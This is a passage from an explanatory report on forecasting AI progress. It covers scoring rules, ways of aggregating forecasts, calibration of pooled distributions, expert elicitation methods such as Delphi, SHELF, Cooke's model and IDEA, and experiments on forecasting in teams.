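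Pinball scores are in the units of the question, so an error of $20 billion in a revenue forecast could outweigh everything a panelist got right about benchmarks. Murphy and colleagues put the scores on a common scale before awarding prizes.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

None of these rules helps with a question that will resolve in 2070, or never. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) argues for also testing how well people predict other forecasters' judgements. It focuses on reciprocal scoring, which *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had described and tested. Organisers recruit people with strong track records and split them into two independent teams. Each person tries to predict the other team's median forecast, and smaller squared errors earn larger prizes.

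If I think the other team is skilled and trying hard to find the truth, my best guess about their answer should be close to my best guess about the true answer. But other strategies can also win. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is stable because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize.

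The lazy answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one person will do the work and believes that careful work leads to the same number. The second assumption is hard to accept for AI, because people who have studied the question for years give very different forecasts.

Reciprocal scoring may give even hard-working forecasters a reason to hide what they think. Suppose someone has good evidence for a probability of 40% but expects the other team's median to be 10%. They should report 40% under the Brier score but 10% under reciprocal scoring, in which case the organisers never learn about the evidence.

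Karger and colleagues' remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This could work for an obscure article, but it won't work for a result that an AI company has told its staff to keep secret, or for a mistaken assumption that both teams share.

The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned online participants to three groups and analysed data from 1,284 people. The accuracy group could win bonuses for accuracy, the reciprocal group could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third group was told that a lottery would decide the bonuses. The groups' median standardised errors, where lower is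 better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. When the researchers scored all five percentiles that people gave, the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

Reciprocal scoring can motivate forecasters about as well as scoring them against the truth, at least when the people whose forecasts they have to match are likely to be nearly right. Superforecasters probably have a decent idea of next month's oil price, but nobody knows whether they can predict what AI will do by 2070. If they can't, the method rewards everyone else for copying their errors.

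### Five forecasts and four ways to combine them

Suppose five panelists give probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% that an AI system will pass some test by 2030. Several of the usual methods use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25.

| Method | Calculation | Combined forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
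|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by five | 15.4% | 0.716 | 0.024 |
| Median | Take the middle one | 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the odds, take the fifth root and convert back | 10.3% | 0.805 | 0.011 |
| The same, extremized by a factor of 2 | Square the combined odds and convert back | 1.3% | 0.974 | 0.0002 |
| *Average of the five individual scores* | | | 0.735 | 0.043 |

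The mean is the right answer if one of the five forecasts is correct and the organisers have no idea which. When probabilities are low, the highest forecasts dominate the mean. Here the 40% forecast contributes 8 of the 15.4 percentage points. If the lowest forecast dropped from 2% to 0.02%, the mean would only fall to 15.0%, whereas the geometric mean of odds would fall to 4.4%.

The median wouldn't move. An organiser who uses it assumes that very high and very low answers are more likely to be mistaken than well informed. That is sensible when some panelists may have misread the question, but it also discards the answer of the one panelist who knows something the others don't.

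The geometric mean of odds gives the difference between forecasts of one in 50 and one in 5,000 as much weight as it would have in a bet. A single forecast of 0% makes the combined result 0%, however confident everyone else is, so organisers usually need to set a minimum above 0%.

The scoring rule can help determine which average to use. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) shows that under a family of rules that includes the Brier score, the mean has the smallest average distance from the individual forecasts. Distance here is the expected loss from reporting one forecast while believing another. Under the logarithmic score, the closest average is the geometric mean of odds if the loss is for believing the average and reporting an individual forecast, and the mean if it is the other way round.

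Organisers can also give more weight to people who have been accurate before. If the person at 40% got half the weight and the others shared the rest equally, the mean would rise to 24.6%. Cooke's method, used in other fields, sets such weights using test questions whose answers the organisers already know. Weighting by past accuracy assumes that skill carries over from the old questions to the new one and that there are enough old questions to tell skill from luck. Equal weights remain the most popular choice. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes an earlier finding that simple averages "seem to work as well as or better than fancier combining methods".

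### What averaging guarantees

If the event happens, the five panelists' Brier scores average 0.735, and the mean forecast scores 0.716. The difference, 0.019, is the variance of the five forecasts. The same is true if the event doesn't happen, when the scores are 0.043 and 0.024. In general,

average individual score = score of the mean forecast + variance of the forecasts.

This follows because each person's error is the error of the mean plus that person's distance from the mean. Squaring that sum and averaging over the panel gives the two terms on the right plus a cross term, which is zero because the distances from the mean add up to zero.

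Since a variance can't be negative, the mean forecast never scores worse than the panelists do on average. Krüger proves a version that also covers forecasts of whole distributions. The guarantee doesn't require panelists to be calibrated or independent, but it is easy to overinterpret.

The mean can still score worse than many of the individual panelists. If the event happens, the panelists at 20% and 40% both score better than the mean. The guarantee also doesn't cover the other methods. In the same case, the median scores 0.810 and the geometric mean of odds scores 0.805, both worse than the panelists' average score.

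Disagreement also does not make the combined forecast more accurate. If five people all said 15.4%, their mean would still score 0.716. For a given mean, more disagreement only worsens the average individual score.

Larger panels do help if people make different mistakes. Suppose n forecasters are right on average, each has an error variance of σ², and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their mean is

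σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If panelists' errors have a correlation of 0.6, a panel of ten has 64% of the error variance of one person, and a panel of 300 has 60.1%. Adding 290 people who read the same papers would barely reduce the variance. The formula also leaves out any bias that the whole panel shares.

### Extremizing depends on who knows what

Extremizing pushes a combined forecast away from 50%, which can be the correct thing to do. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) explains why with an example. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip of the drawn coin come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3.

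The combined forecast should be 2/3 if both saw the same flip, and 4/5 if they saw different flips, because then there have been two heads in a row. Extremizing by a factor of 2 produces exactly this change, raising the odds from 2 to 4. But the individual forecasts are identical in the two cases, so any formula that uses only the forecasts gives the same answer in both.

The coin example starts from even odds. When forecasters start from somewhere else and then find independent pieces of evidence, the combined odds are

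starting odds × (first forecaster's odds ÷ starting odds) × (second forecaster's odds ÷ starting odds), and so on.

Applied to the panel of five, this gives very different combined forecasts from the same five numbers, depending on where the panelists started. If they all started from 50%, each of them found evidence against the event, and the combined forecast should be about 0.002%. If they all started from 2%, one found nothing and the other four found separate reasons to think the event more likely, so the combined forecast should be about 99%.

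Panelists never have wholly separate evidence, so neither extreme is realistic. But the example shows that standard extremizing can push forecasts of unlikely events in the wrong direction. It moves a forecast away from 50%, but evidence should move it away from where people started, which may be a low base rate for an unusual development in AI.

For the five-person panel, moving the forecast from 10.3% to 1.3% improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is below 5.8%, halfway between the two. If the event happens, the score worsens from 0.805 to 0.974.

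Extremizing worsens the score of a crowd that leans the wrong way. The superforecasters' low medians for the three AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament had an average Brier score of 0.77. Extremizing them by a factor of 2 would have pushed all three below 6% and worsened the average score to 0.95.

Extremizing makes less sense after panelists have discussed their forecasts. Before they talk, they may hold different evidence, so the combined forecast should perhaps be more extreme than any individual one. Once they have exchanged reasons, each person's forecast already includes much of what the others knew, and applying the same extremizing factor to both rounds would count that evidence twice.

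### Measuring agreement

Organisers can measure agreement as soon as the forecasts arrive. One common measure is the interquartile range of the panelists' individual medians, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of those estimates. A few extreme answers barely affect it, but a sizeable minority may not affect it either. If 80 of 100 panelists say 60% and the other 20 say 5%, the interquartile range is zero.

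The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, would be 22 percentage points for that panel. Organisers can calculate it before and after a discussion to see how much the forecasts converged. The standard deviation works poorly for very small probabilities. Forecasts of 0.01% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, even though the second is a hundred times the first. Comparing the odds would reveal this difference.

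Both measures use only central estimates. If panelists also give ranges, organisers can fit a distribution to each person's answers and split the total variance of the pool in two:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of the panelists' means.

Within-forecaster uncertainty is the average of the forecasters' variances, and between-forecaster disagreement is the variance of their means. In a hypothetical example, three panelists forecast a benchmark score, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. They discuss their forecasts, and the score turns out to be 80.

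| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Panelists' means | 40, 60, 80 | 50, 52, 54 |
| Standard deviation of the means | 16.3 | 1.6 |
| Within-forecaster variance | 100 | 100 |
| Between-forecaster variance | 266.7 | 2.7 |
| Share of variance from disagreement | 73% | 3% |
| Error of the combined mean | 20 | 28 |

The panel now agrees almost completely, but its forecast is worse because the panelist who was right moved toward the others. The outcome was about one standard deviation from the centre of the pooled forecast before the discussion and almost three afterwards. If the panelists had moved to 78, 80 and 82 instead, every measure of agreement would look the same and the error would be zero.

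The share of variance can mislead even without a discussion. If each of the original panelists doubled their standard deviation to 20, disagreement's share would fall from 73% to 40%, even though no one's central estimate had changed. Organisers should therefore report the amounts of variance as well as the shares.

The split between within-forecaster and between-forecaster variance depends partly on assumptions about the shape of each forecast. Murphy and colleagues, who found a roughly even split across LEAP's questions, usually asked only for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They had to use standard curves to fill in the half of each person's probability that lies outside that range. Suppose someone gives 50 and 70 as their 25th and 75th percentiles. A normal curve through those points has a variance of about 220. A Laplace curve, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, has a variance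 of about 416. If between-forecaster variance were 220 and everyone's range were this wide, the within-forecaster share would be 50% with the normal curve and 65% with the Laplace curve.

### Why pooling good forecasts gives a range that is too wide

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of different calibrated probabilities is miscalibrated unless all the weight goes to one forecaster.

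An invented example shows what goes wrong. A benchmark score will be 60, plus or minus 10 points depending on whether a new training method works, and plus or minus another 10 depending on whether enough chips arrive. The two outcomes are independent, and each is equally likely to go either way. One panelist knows about the training method, and the other knows about the chips.

If the method works but the chips don't arrive, the first panelist gives scores of 60 and 80 equal chances, and the second gives 40 and 60 equal chances. Averaging their distributions gives a 25% chance of 40, a 50% chance of 60 and a 25% chance of 80. But the score is always 60 when the pooled forecast gives these chances. If the method works and the chips arrive, both panelists give 60 and 80 equal chances, and so does the pooled forecast, but the score is always 80.

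Each panelist is perfectly calibrated, since the results they give a 50% chance happen half the time, but the pool gives a 50% chance to results that always happen. Averaged over all the cases, the pool's variance is 150, while the squared error of its mean is 50. That error is half of either panelist's, so the pool has the better central estimate, but its range is too wide. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes this as a general hazard of seeking diverse forecasts, which can improve the central estimate but make the stated uncertainty less accurate.

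*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the proof to forecasts of quantities, using the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome lands. For a calibrated forecaster, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The pooled forecast's percentile is the average of the panelists' percentiles, and averaging pulls it towards the middle unless theirs always coincide. Too many outcomes therefore land near the centre of the pooled distribution.

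In practice this can be an advantage, because individual ranges are often too narrow and pooling widens them. Murphy and colleagues use a pool to show the variety of opinion in LEAP, but caution that it may not be the most accurate way to combine the forecasts.

Another option is to average the panelists' quantiles. For normal distributions centred on 40, 60 and 80, each with a standard deviation of 10, this gives a distribution centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 10, so the panelists' disagreement doesn't widen the result. Pooling gives the same centre and a standard deviation of 19. Krüger finds that averaging quantiles can produce better-calibrated ranges than pooling, but it doesn't guarantee full calibration either.

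If the two panelists in the benchmark example told each other what they knew, both would forecast the score exactly. Gneiting and Ranjan call combining people's information the theoretically optimal strategy, and they quote earlier researchers on why it is seldom possible: there is too much data, companies keep some of it confidential, and experts often can't identify what their intuitions rest on. The advantage of combining information is the best theoretical argument for discussion, but it applies only if people exchange evidence. The three panelists who converged on 52 may have told each other only how confident they were.

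Organisers can't tell from the mathematics alone which of these cases describes a real panel. The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the members' evidence overlaps, and the right way to combine ranges depends on how overconfident the members are. Organisers can estimate both from resolved questions, but panels on AI have few of those, and most cover only a year or two. Forecast errors also tend to be correlated across questions. If models improve faster than expected one year, forecasts for thirty benchmarks may all be too low for the same reason, so the thirty results could contain little more information than a handful of independent ones.

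## Expert elicitation in other fields: Delphi, SHELF, Cooke's method and IDEA

When data are scarce, researchers in many fields ask experts for numerical estimates, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, how dangerous a volcano is, or how often a new piece of engineering will fail. Delphi, SHELF, Cooke's classical model and IDEA are established procedures for collecting these estimates. They differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other, when they give their estimates, and how the organisers combine them.

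### Delphi

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi for forecasting in the 1950s. The experts never meet; each answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and each expert can revise their answers. The process repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.

Because the experts don't know who said what, they can't defer to a famous colleague or dismiss a junior one. But an expert who doubts a claim can't ask the person who made it to explain, and has to rely on the organisers to summarise the arguments fairly.

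Delphi has a long record of use, but much of it reveals little about the method's accuracy. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers have used Delphi to set research agendas in medicine, art therapy and school counselling. No later event can prove a research agenda right or wrong. Randomised experiments comparing Delphi with other kinds of group are better evidence of accuracy.

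In a variant called the policy Delphi, the organisers recruit people with different views and try to bring out the full range of opinion, rather than agreement, on a question that has no single correct answer.

### SHELF

Statisticians at the University of Sheffield developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which centres on a meeting of experts. Beforehand, the organisers circulate a dossier of evidence and train the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities. At the meeting, each expert first writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles without consulting anyone. A facilitator fits a curve to each person's numbers and shows the group all the curves. The experts explain why their judgements differ, then agree on one distribution.

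In SHELF, the facilitator asks the experts to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, even if their own views still differ. Suppose three experts expect benchmark scores of 40, 60 and 80. The expert who expects 80 can accept a probability curve centred on 60 if it is wide enough to make 80 unsurprising.

This depends on a good facilitator and on experts who treat each other's arguments fairly. There is also no second private round, so the organisers can't tell whether an expert who accepted the final curve was persuaded or just gave in.

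Pharmaceutical companies have used SHELF when planning clinical trials. The agreed curve can serve as a prior, the starting belief that a statistician updates as data come in. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) examines this use. SHELF doesn't include questions with known answers, so an ordinary workshop doesn't score the experts' accuracy. If a trial later measures the quantity, researchers can check one curve against one outcome, which is far too little to judge calibration.

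### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's method tests the experts before anyone relies on them. The organisers write seed questions, whose answers they know and the experts don't, and mix them with the target questions they care about. The experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. They don't need to meet or see each other's answers.

The organisers then score each expert's calibration and informativeness on the seed questions. The calibration score depends on how often the true values fell in each part of the expert's ranges. About 5% should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the median, and so on. The score is a p-value, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges. The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight,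 then use the weights to average the experts' distributions for the target questions.

For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), a facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices, and the experts then forecast future changes. The seed and target questions were about the same kind of quantity, so the seed questions were a relevant test of the experts' ability to forecast food prices.

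An invented example with ten seed questions shows how strongly the weights can favour calibration. In it, each expert's misses are split evenly above and below their ranges, and the other outcomes are split evenly around their medians.

| Expert | Outcomes outside the 5%–95% range | Calibration score | Informativeness (assumed) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 84% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% |
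| C | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.5% |

C gives the narrowest ranges and has almost no influence. Organisers often use an "optimised" version of the method, which drops everyone below a minimum calibration score. They choose the minimum that makes the combined forecast do best on the seed questions.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reanalysed 45 published studies with 453 experts. Each study had 7 to 21 seed questions, with a median of 10. About 75% of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05. If they had all been well calibrated and the questions had been independent, only about 5% should have scored that low.

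Optimised weighting typically gives nearly all the weight to one or two experts. In a study of political violence, all 15 experts who answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet one of them received 98.2% of the weight. That expert was only the best calibrated of a poorly calibrated panel, so the high weight is no reason to trust their forecasts.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

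Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights and with using only the best expert. Their results favoured performance weights, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) identifies two problems with the comparison. Cooke and Goossens tested the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them, and they measured success by calibration times informativeness, which is also the formula that produced the weights. A method could therefore score well in this comparison without being useful on new questions.

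One solution is to hold back some of the seed questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 with 33 studies, setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33. This dealt with the first problem but not the second, since they still multiplied calibration by informativeness. The equal-weight forecasts were better calibrated, but the performance-weighted ones scored higher because their ranges were much narrower.

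Calleo's simulations used the pinball score instead. Eight simulated experts answered 20 seed questions and then 40 new ones. On the new questions, the combined forecast's penalty was 16% to 19% lower with the plain weights than with equal weights. The optimised weights gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and lost most of that benefit, with a penalty between 6% lower and 1% higher than with equal weights.

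The simulated experts had the same faults, including the same degree of bias, on the seed and target questions, so performance on the seeds was bound to be informative about performance on the targets. Real experts, however, may be well calibrated about last year's food prices and badly calibrated about next year's.

Critics have also objected that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions and that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule. An expert could raise their score by giving some ranges so wide that they can't miss and others so narrow that they almost certainly will, until the overall frequencies match the stated probabilities. On the evidence so far, it seems reasonable to give less weight to people who do clearly badly on relevant questions, but there is much less support for relying only on the top scorer.

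### IDEA

In IDEA, the procedure described in the first section, experts investigate, discuss and estimate again in private, and the organisers then aggregate their answers. Researchers in Australia developed it as a modified Delphi that groups could run remotely.

For each question, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites IDEA's developers for the claim that letting experts choose their own confidence level reduces bias in their ranges.

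The organisers then have to convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose one expert's best guess is 55, and she is 60% confident that the true value lies between 40 and 70. To get an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives 35 to 75. This conversion is rough because it assumes that the width of the range grows in proportion to the confidence level.

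The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage participants to question their reasoning, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Participants don't have to agree, and the organisers usually average the second-round estimates or take the median.

In 2018 Victoria Hemming and colleagues published a field test in which 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups, forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined forecasts almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved on the first. Everyone followed the same procedure, so the improvement could have come from the discussion or just from a second chance to think. The test was also small, since it covered only 14 outcomes on one reef.

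### How the four compare

| | Delphi | SHELF | Cooke's model | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Experts don't know who gave which answer | None in the meeting | Answers can stay confidential | Estimates are private, but experts meet |
| Discussion | Written, through the organisers | Live, with a facilitator | Not required | Live or online, between two estimates |
| Forced consensus | No, though many studies seek it | One agreed distribution | No | No |
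| Weighting | Usually equal | The group settles it by argument | By performance on seed questions | Usually equal |
| Main cost | Long gaps between rounds, and dropouts | A skilled facilitator and everyone's time at once | Writing good seed questions | Two rounds and a meeting |

Of these methods, IDEA is the closest to a structured forecasting exercise with discussion. In both, participants give private estimates with written reasons, discuss their evidence, and then give private estimates again before anyone combines them. Organisers can therefore see how much each person's estimate changed, which they can't do with SHELF because it records each expert's initial estimate but not their final one.

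IDEA organisers, however, mostly want an estimate for a particular decision, so they may never score it, and they treat disagreement as something to discuss before reaching that estimate. In the exercise described earlier, disagreement is itself a result, and the organisers can turn its causes into new forecasting questions. They also usually ask for fixed percentiles, which they can score without the conversion step.

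### Delphi and IDEA studies of AI

In most Delphi studies of AI, experts have judged what matters or what should happen, rather than predicted what score a model will reach. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports that published Delphi work on AI has concentrated on single sectors such as healthcare, education and manufacturing. It cites Alon and colleagues (2025) on the shortage of Delphi studies about AI governance.

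Gruetzemacher and colleagues used Delphi to decide what AI forecasting researchers should study. They invited 32 experts, and 15 took part. In the first round, the participants answered four open questions, including which research questions and methods deserved priority. The facilitators merged the answers into lists and sent the lists back for comment. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

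The experts gave their highest importance rating, 4.62, to the question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress, whether with historical data or near-term progress. Among the methods, they gave 4.52 to combinations of statistics and judgement, 3.69 to Delphi itself and 2.99 to forecasting tournaments. Training people to be well calibrated came last, at 2.79. Only six to eight people rated each item, so small differences mean little. Still, the low rating for calibration training is odd given how highly the panel rated validation.

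Panels can be much larger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three monthly rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Between rounds they saw histograms of the panel's answers and read anonymous comments from other experts.

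The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments continued as usual. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For dangerous AI capabilities alone, the average was 21.5%. Depending on how much the risks overlap, such answers could imply a chance of at least one catastrophe from about 22% to more than 85%. Each expert rated risks separately, and only in areas they knew, so nobody had to reconcile the numbers, and more rounds of the same questions wouldn't have exposed the problem.

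The scale also had a gap between two of its levels. After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the upper limit of the level below at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belonged to neither.

Three rounds didn't settle the main disagreements. Experts still differed sharply over how likely catastrophe is, and Saeri and colleagues conclude that Delphi exposes such disagreements "rather than resolves" them. They suggest following up with adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Stahl and others ran a three-stage Delphi on AI ethics and human rights to find agreement, but it ended without a clear consensus.

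Ojanen and colleagues used a policy Delphi to study European AI governance. They invited 203 people, of whom 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds and only 12 in both. The researchers let newcomers join in the second round and asked mostly new questions. This suited their aim of collecting a wide range of views, but it makes it impossible to measure whether feedback changed people's minds. The panel tended to think that the policies it found most desirable, such as giving citizens a greater say, were less likely to happen. If the same people had made forecasts without judging desirability and likelihood separately, they might have mixed what they hoped for with what they expected.

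Researchers have also used IDEA for more quantitative questions. In the study that mapped benchmark data to risk, cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. They then estimated the probability that a criminal group using the model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. Repeating this with harder tasks produced a curve from benchmark performance to risk. The curve shows the experts' assumptions, but researchers can't score it in the ordinary way because no one will observe many similar groups using models of each strength.

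The experts' workload grows quickly with the number of risk factors and tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a ransomware model with ten risk factors and five benchmark tasks, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate required four numbers and a written rationale, for a total of 200 numbers and 50 rationales per expert in the first round alone. Superforecasters then ran an online workshop in which the experts discussed their estimates.

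Few people know enough about both AI development and a field such as biosecurity or cybercrime to answer questions like these. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants worried about this shortage and the cost of elicitation. Some wanted to test language models as substitutes for experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a procedure in which models play both the experts and the mediator.

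### A workshop for forecasters who don't know the subject

Delphi assumes that the panelists already know the subject. The members of one group of forecasters were good at forecasting but didn't necessarily know much about AI. So over about eight months of mostly weekly sessions, they developed a format that adds research time and shared model-building to the usual two rounds.

Between 4 and 12 people take part. They first clarify what the question means, make individual forecasts and discuss them. Then they research the question together by looking for similar past cases (the outside view), working through what might cause the outcome (the inside view), listing the main uncertainties, sketching scenarios and writing down what would change their minds. After another discussion, everyone makes a new individual forecast, and the group compares the changes.

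Most of this happens in silence, in a shared document. Several people can work on different points at once, whereas in an ordinary meeting everyone has to listen to one speaker. Participants put tags in the text to ask for information or support a point. In one session, the group forecast whether there would be a two-year period in which the computing used for AI failed to double.

The organisers were confident that the sessions helped people understand the questions. They were less sure that the sessions avoided groupthink, since participants could see who wrote what, and they wanted to try an anonymous version. They based these views on their experience of the sessions rather than a comparison of scores. Researching together can also make forecasts less independent, because one person can find a persuasive but misleading chart and share it with the whole group.

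### Finding calibration questions for AI

Cooke's method is the hardest of the four to transfer to AI because its seed questions need answers that the organisers know and the experts don't. A food-price expert is unlikely to remember how much the price of carrots changed in a given year, but many AI researchers know the headline benchmark scores of the past few years, so questions about those scores would test memory. Using obscure benchmarks would avoid this problem, but might test little more than familiarity with trivia.

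Old answers also go out of date. Someone who was well calibrated about models in 2022 may have relied on assumptions about cost, training methods or the pace of releases that no longer hold. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Organisers can instead ask about the near future and wait for the outcomes. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* prefers seed questions about events that haven't happened yet to questions about the past. A panel could forecast 20 benchmark scores six months ahead, and the organisers could use the results to weight its members' forecasts for 2030. Nobody can look up the answers, and the questions are about current systems. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested a similar trial, forecasting a language benchmark score a few months ahead from the sizes of the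 largest model and the largest cleaned dataset.

A standing panel could do this continuously, using each wave's short-run questions as seeds for the next. The organisers would need to keep the same panellists. They would also need to ask for the long-run forecasts again once the seeds resolved, because AI can change a lot in six months.

Forecast errors on AI benchmarks tend to be correlated, so 20 seed questions about them may carry only as much information as far fewer independent questions. Calleo found this kind of dependence in a study of oil markets and economic growth, where 20 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. In Calleo's model, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.5, no set of them, however large, can carry more information than about seven independent questions.

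This can change how an expert is judged. In the earlier example, C missed six of ten questions and scored 0.002. If those ten questions counted as only five, C's corrected score would be about 0.06, and the evidence against C would no longer look overwhelming.

Shared surprises distort the weights less than the scores, because they lower everyone's score together. In Calleo's simulations, correcting for these surprises did not improve the combined forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse. But the surprises didn't affect everyone equally. When the seed questions were strongly related, the uncorrected score fell below 0.05 for about a quarter of the well-calibrated generalists, who had no special information about individual questions. Superforecasters on an AI panel might get similarly low scores after a year of unexpectedly fast progress, despite being well calibrated.

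It is also unclear how far skill at six-month forecasts carries over to longer ones. Extending a recent trend may be enough to predict next summer's scores, but a forecast for 2035 depends on whether the trend can last. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. Organisers can still use short-run benchmark questions to identify people whose ranges are far too narrow. If they also use these questions to weight forecasters, they would do better to adjust the weights modestly than to base the 2035 forecast only on whoever did best last summer. They can also publish the equal-weight result beside the weighted one.

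## Controlled experiments on group discussion

The Great Barrier Reef test of IDEA couldn't separate the effect of discussion from that of a second chance to think. Researchers can separate the two by randomly assigning forecasters to discuss or work alone. Letting forecasters choose wouldn't work, because people who enjoy discussing forecasts probably also follow the news more closely.

### Teams in a geopolitical tournament

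In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, began a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, used the tournament to run experiments on its volunteers. The volunteers forecast, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They could update their answers until a question closed, and questions stayed open for about 100 days on average.

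*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) reports results for 199 questions over two years. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25. Teams exchanged reasons, news articles and criticism on a website. Team members were the most accurate, followed by people who only saw the distribution, then those who saw no other forecasts.

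Some people in each condition also received about 45 minutes of training in techniques such as starting from how often similar events had happened before. The second year compared only people working alone and teams, which now had up to 15 members. The table shows average Brier scores for that year on a scale from 0 to 2, twice the range used earlier.

| | Forecasts in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
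|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among untrained people, team members' scores were 17% lower (better) than solo forecasters' in the first week and 38% lower in the last. In the first year, the gaps were 5% and 29%. Teamwork seems to have helped most when a question was close to resolving and there was fresh news to share. Those conditions are a poor match for a question about AI in 2030, because people need the early forecasts.

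Discussion may not fully explain the teams' accuracy. The researchers also taught teams how to explain forecasts and criticise them constructively, and showed them leaderboards of team scores. Members who commented more were more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2), but they chose how much to comment. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a follow-up on 743 participants, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy, and people with these traits may also comment more.

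These scores are for individuals, so they may not show how accurate a combined forecast would be. As the mathematics of averaging showed, the average individual score equals the score of the mean forecast plus the variance of the individual forecasts. If team members simply adopt their team's average forecast, the variance disappears and their scores improve, but the average forecast doesn't change. This could explain the whole benefit of seeing the crowd's forecasts. Team members did better still, so they probably learned something from each other's reasons, unless their forecasts just moved closer together.

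In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a prediction market or to answer a "prediction poll", where they gave probabilities, alone or in teams, and received Brier scores. Across 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. Team polls beat the market only after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. This combination of teams and an algorithm was the most accurate method, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*.

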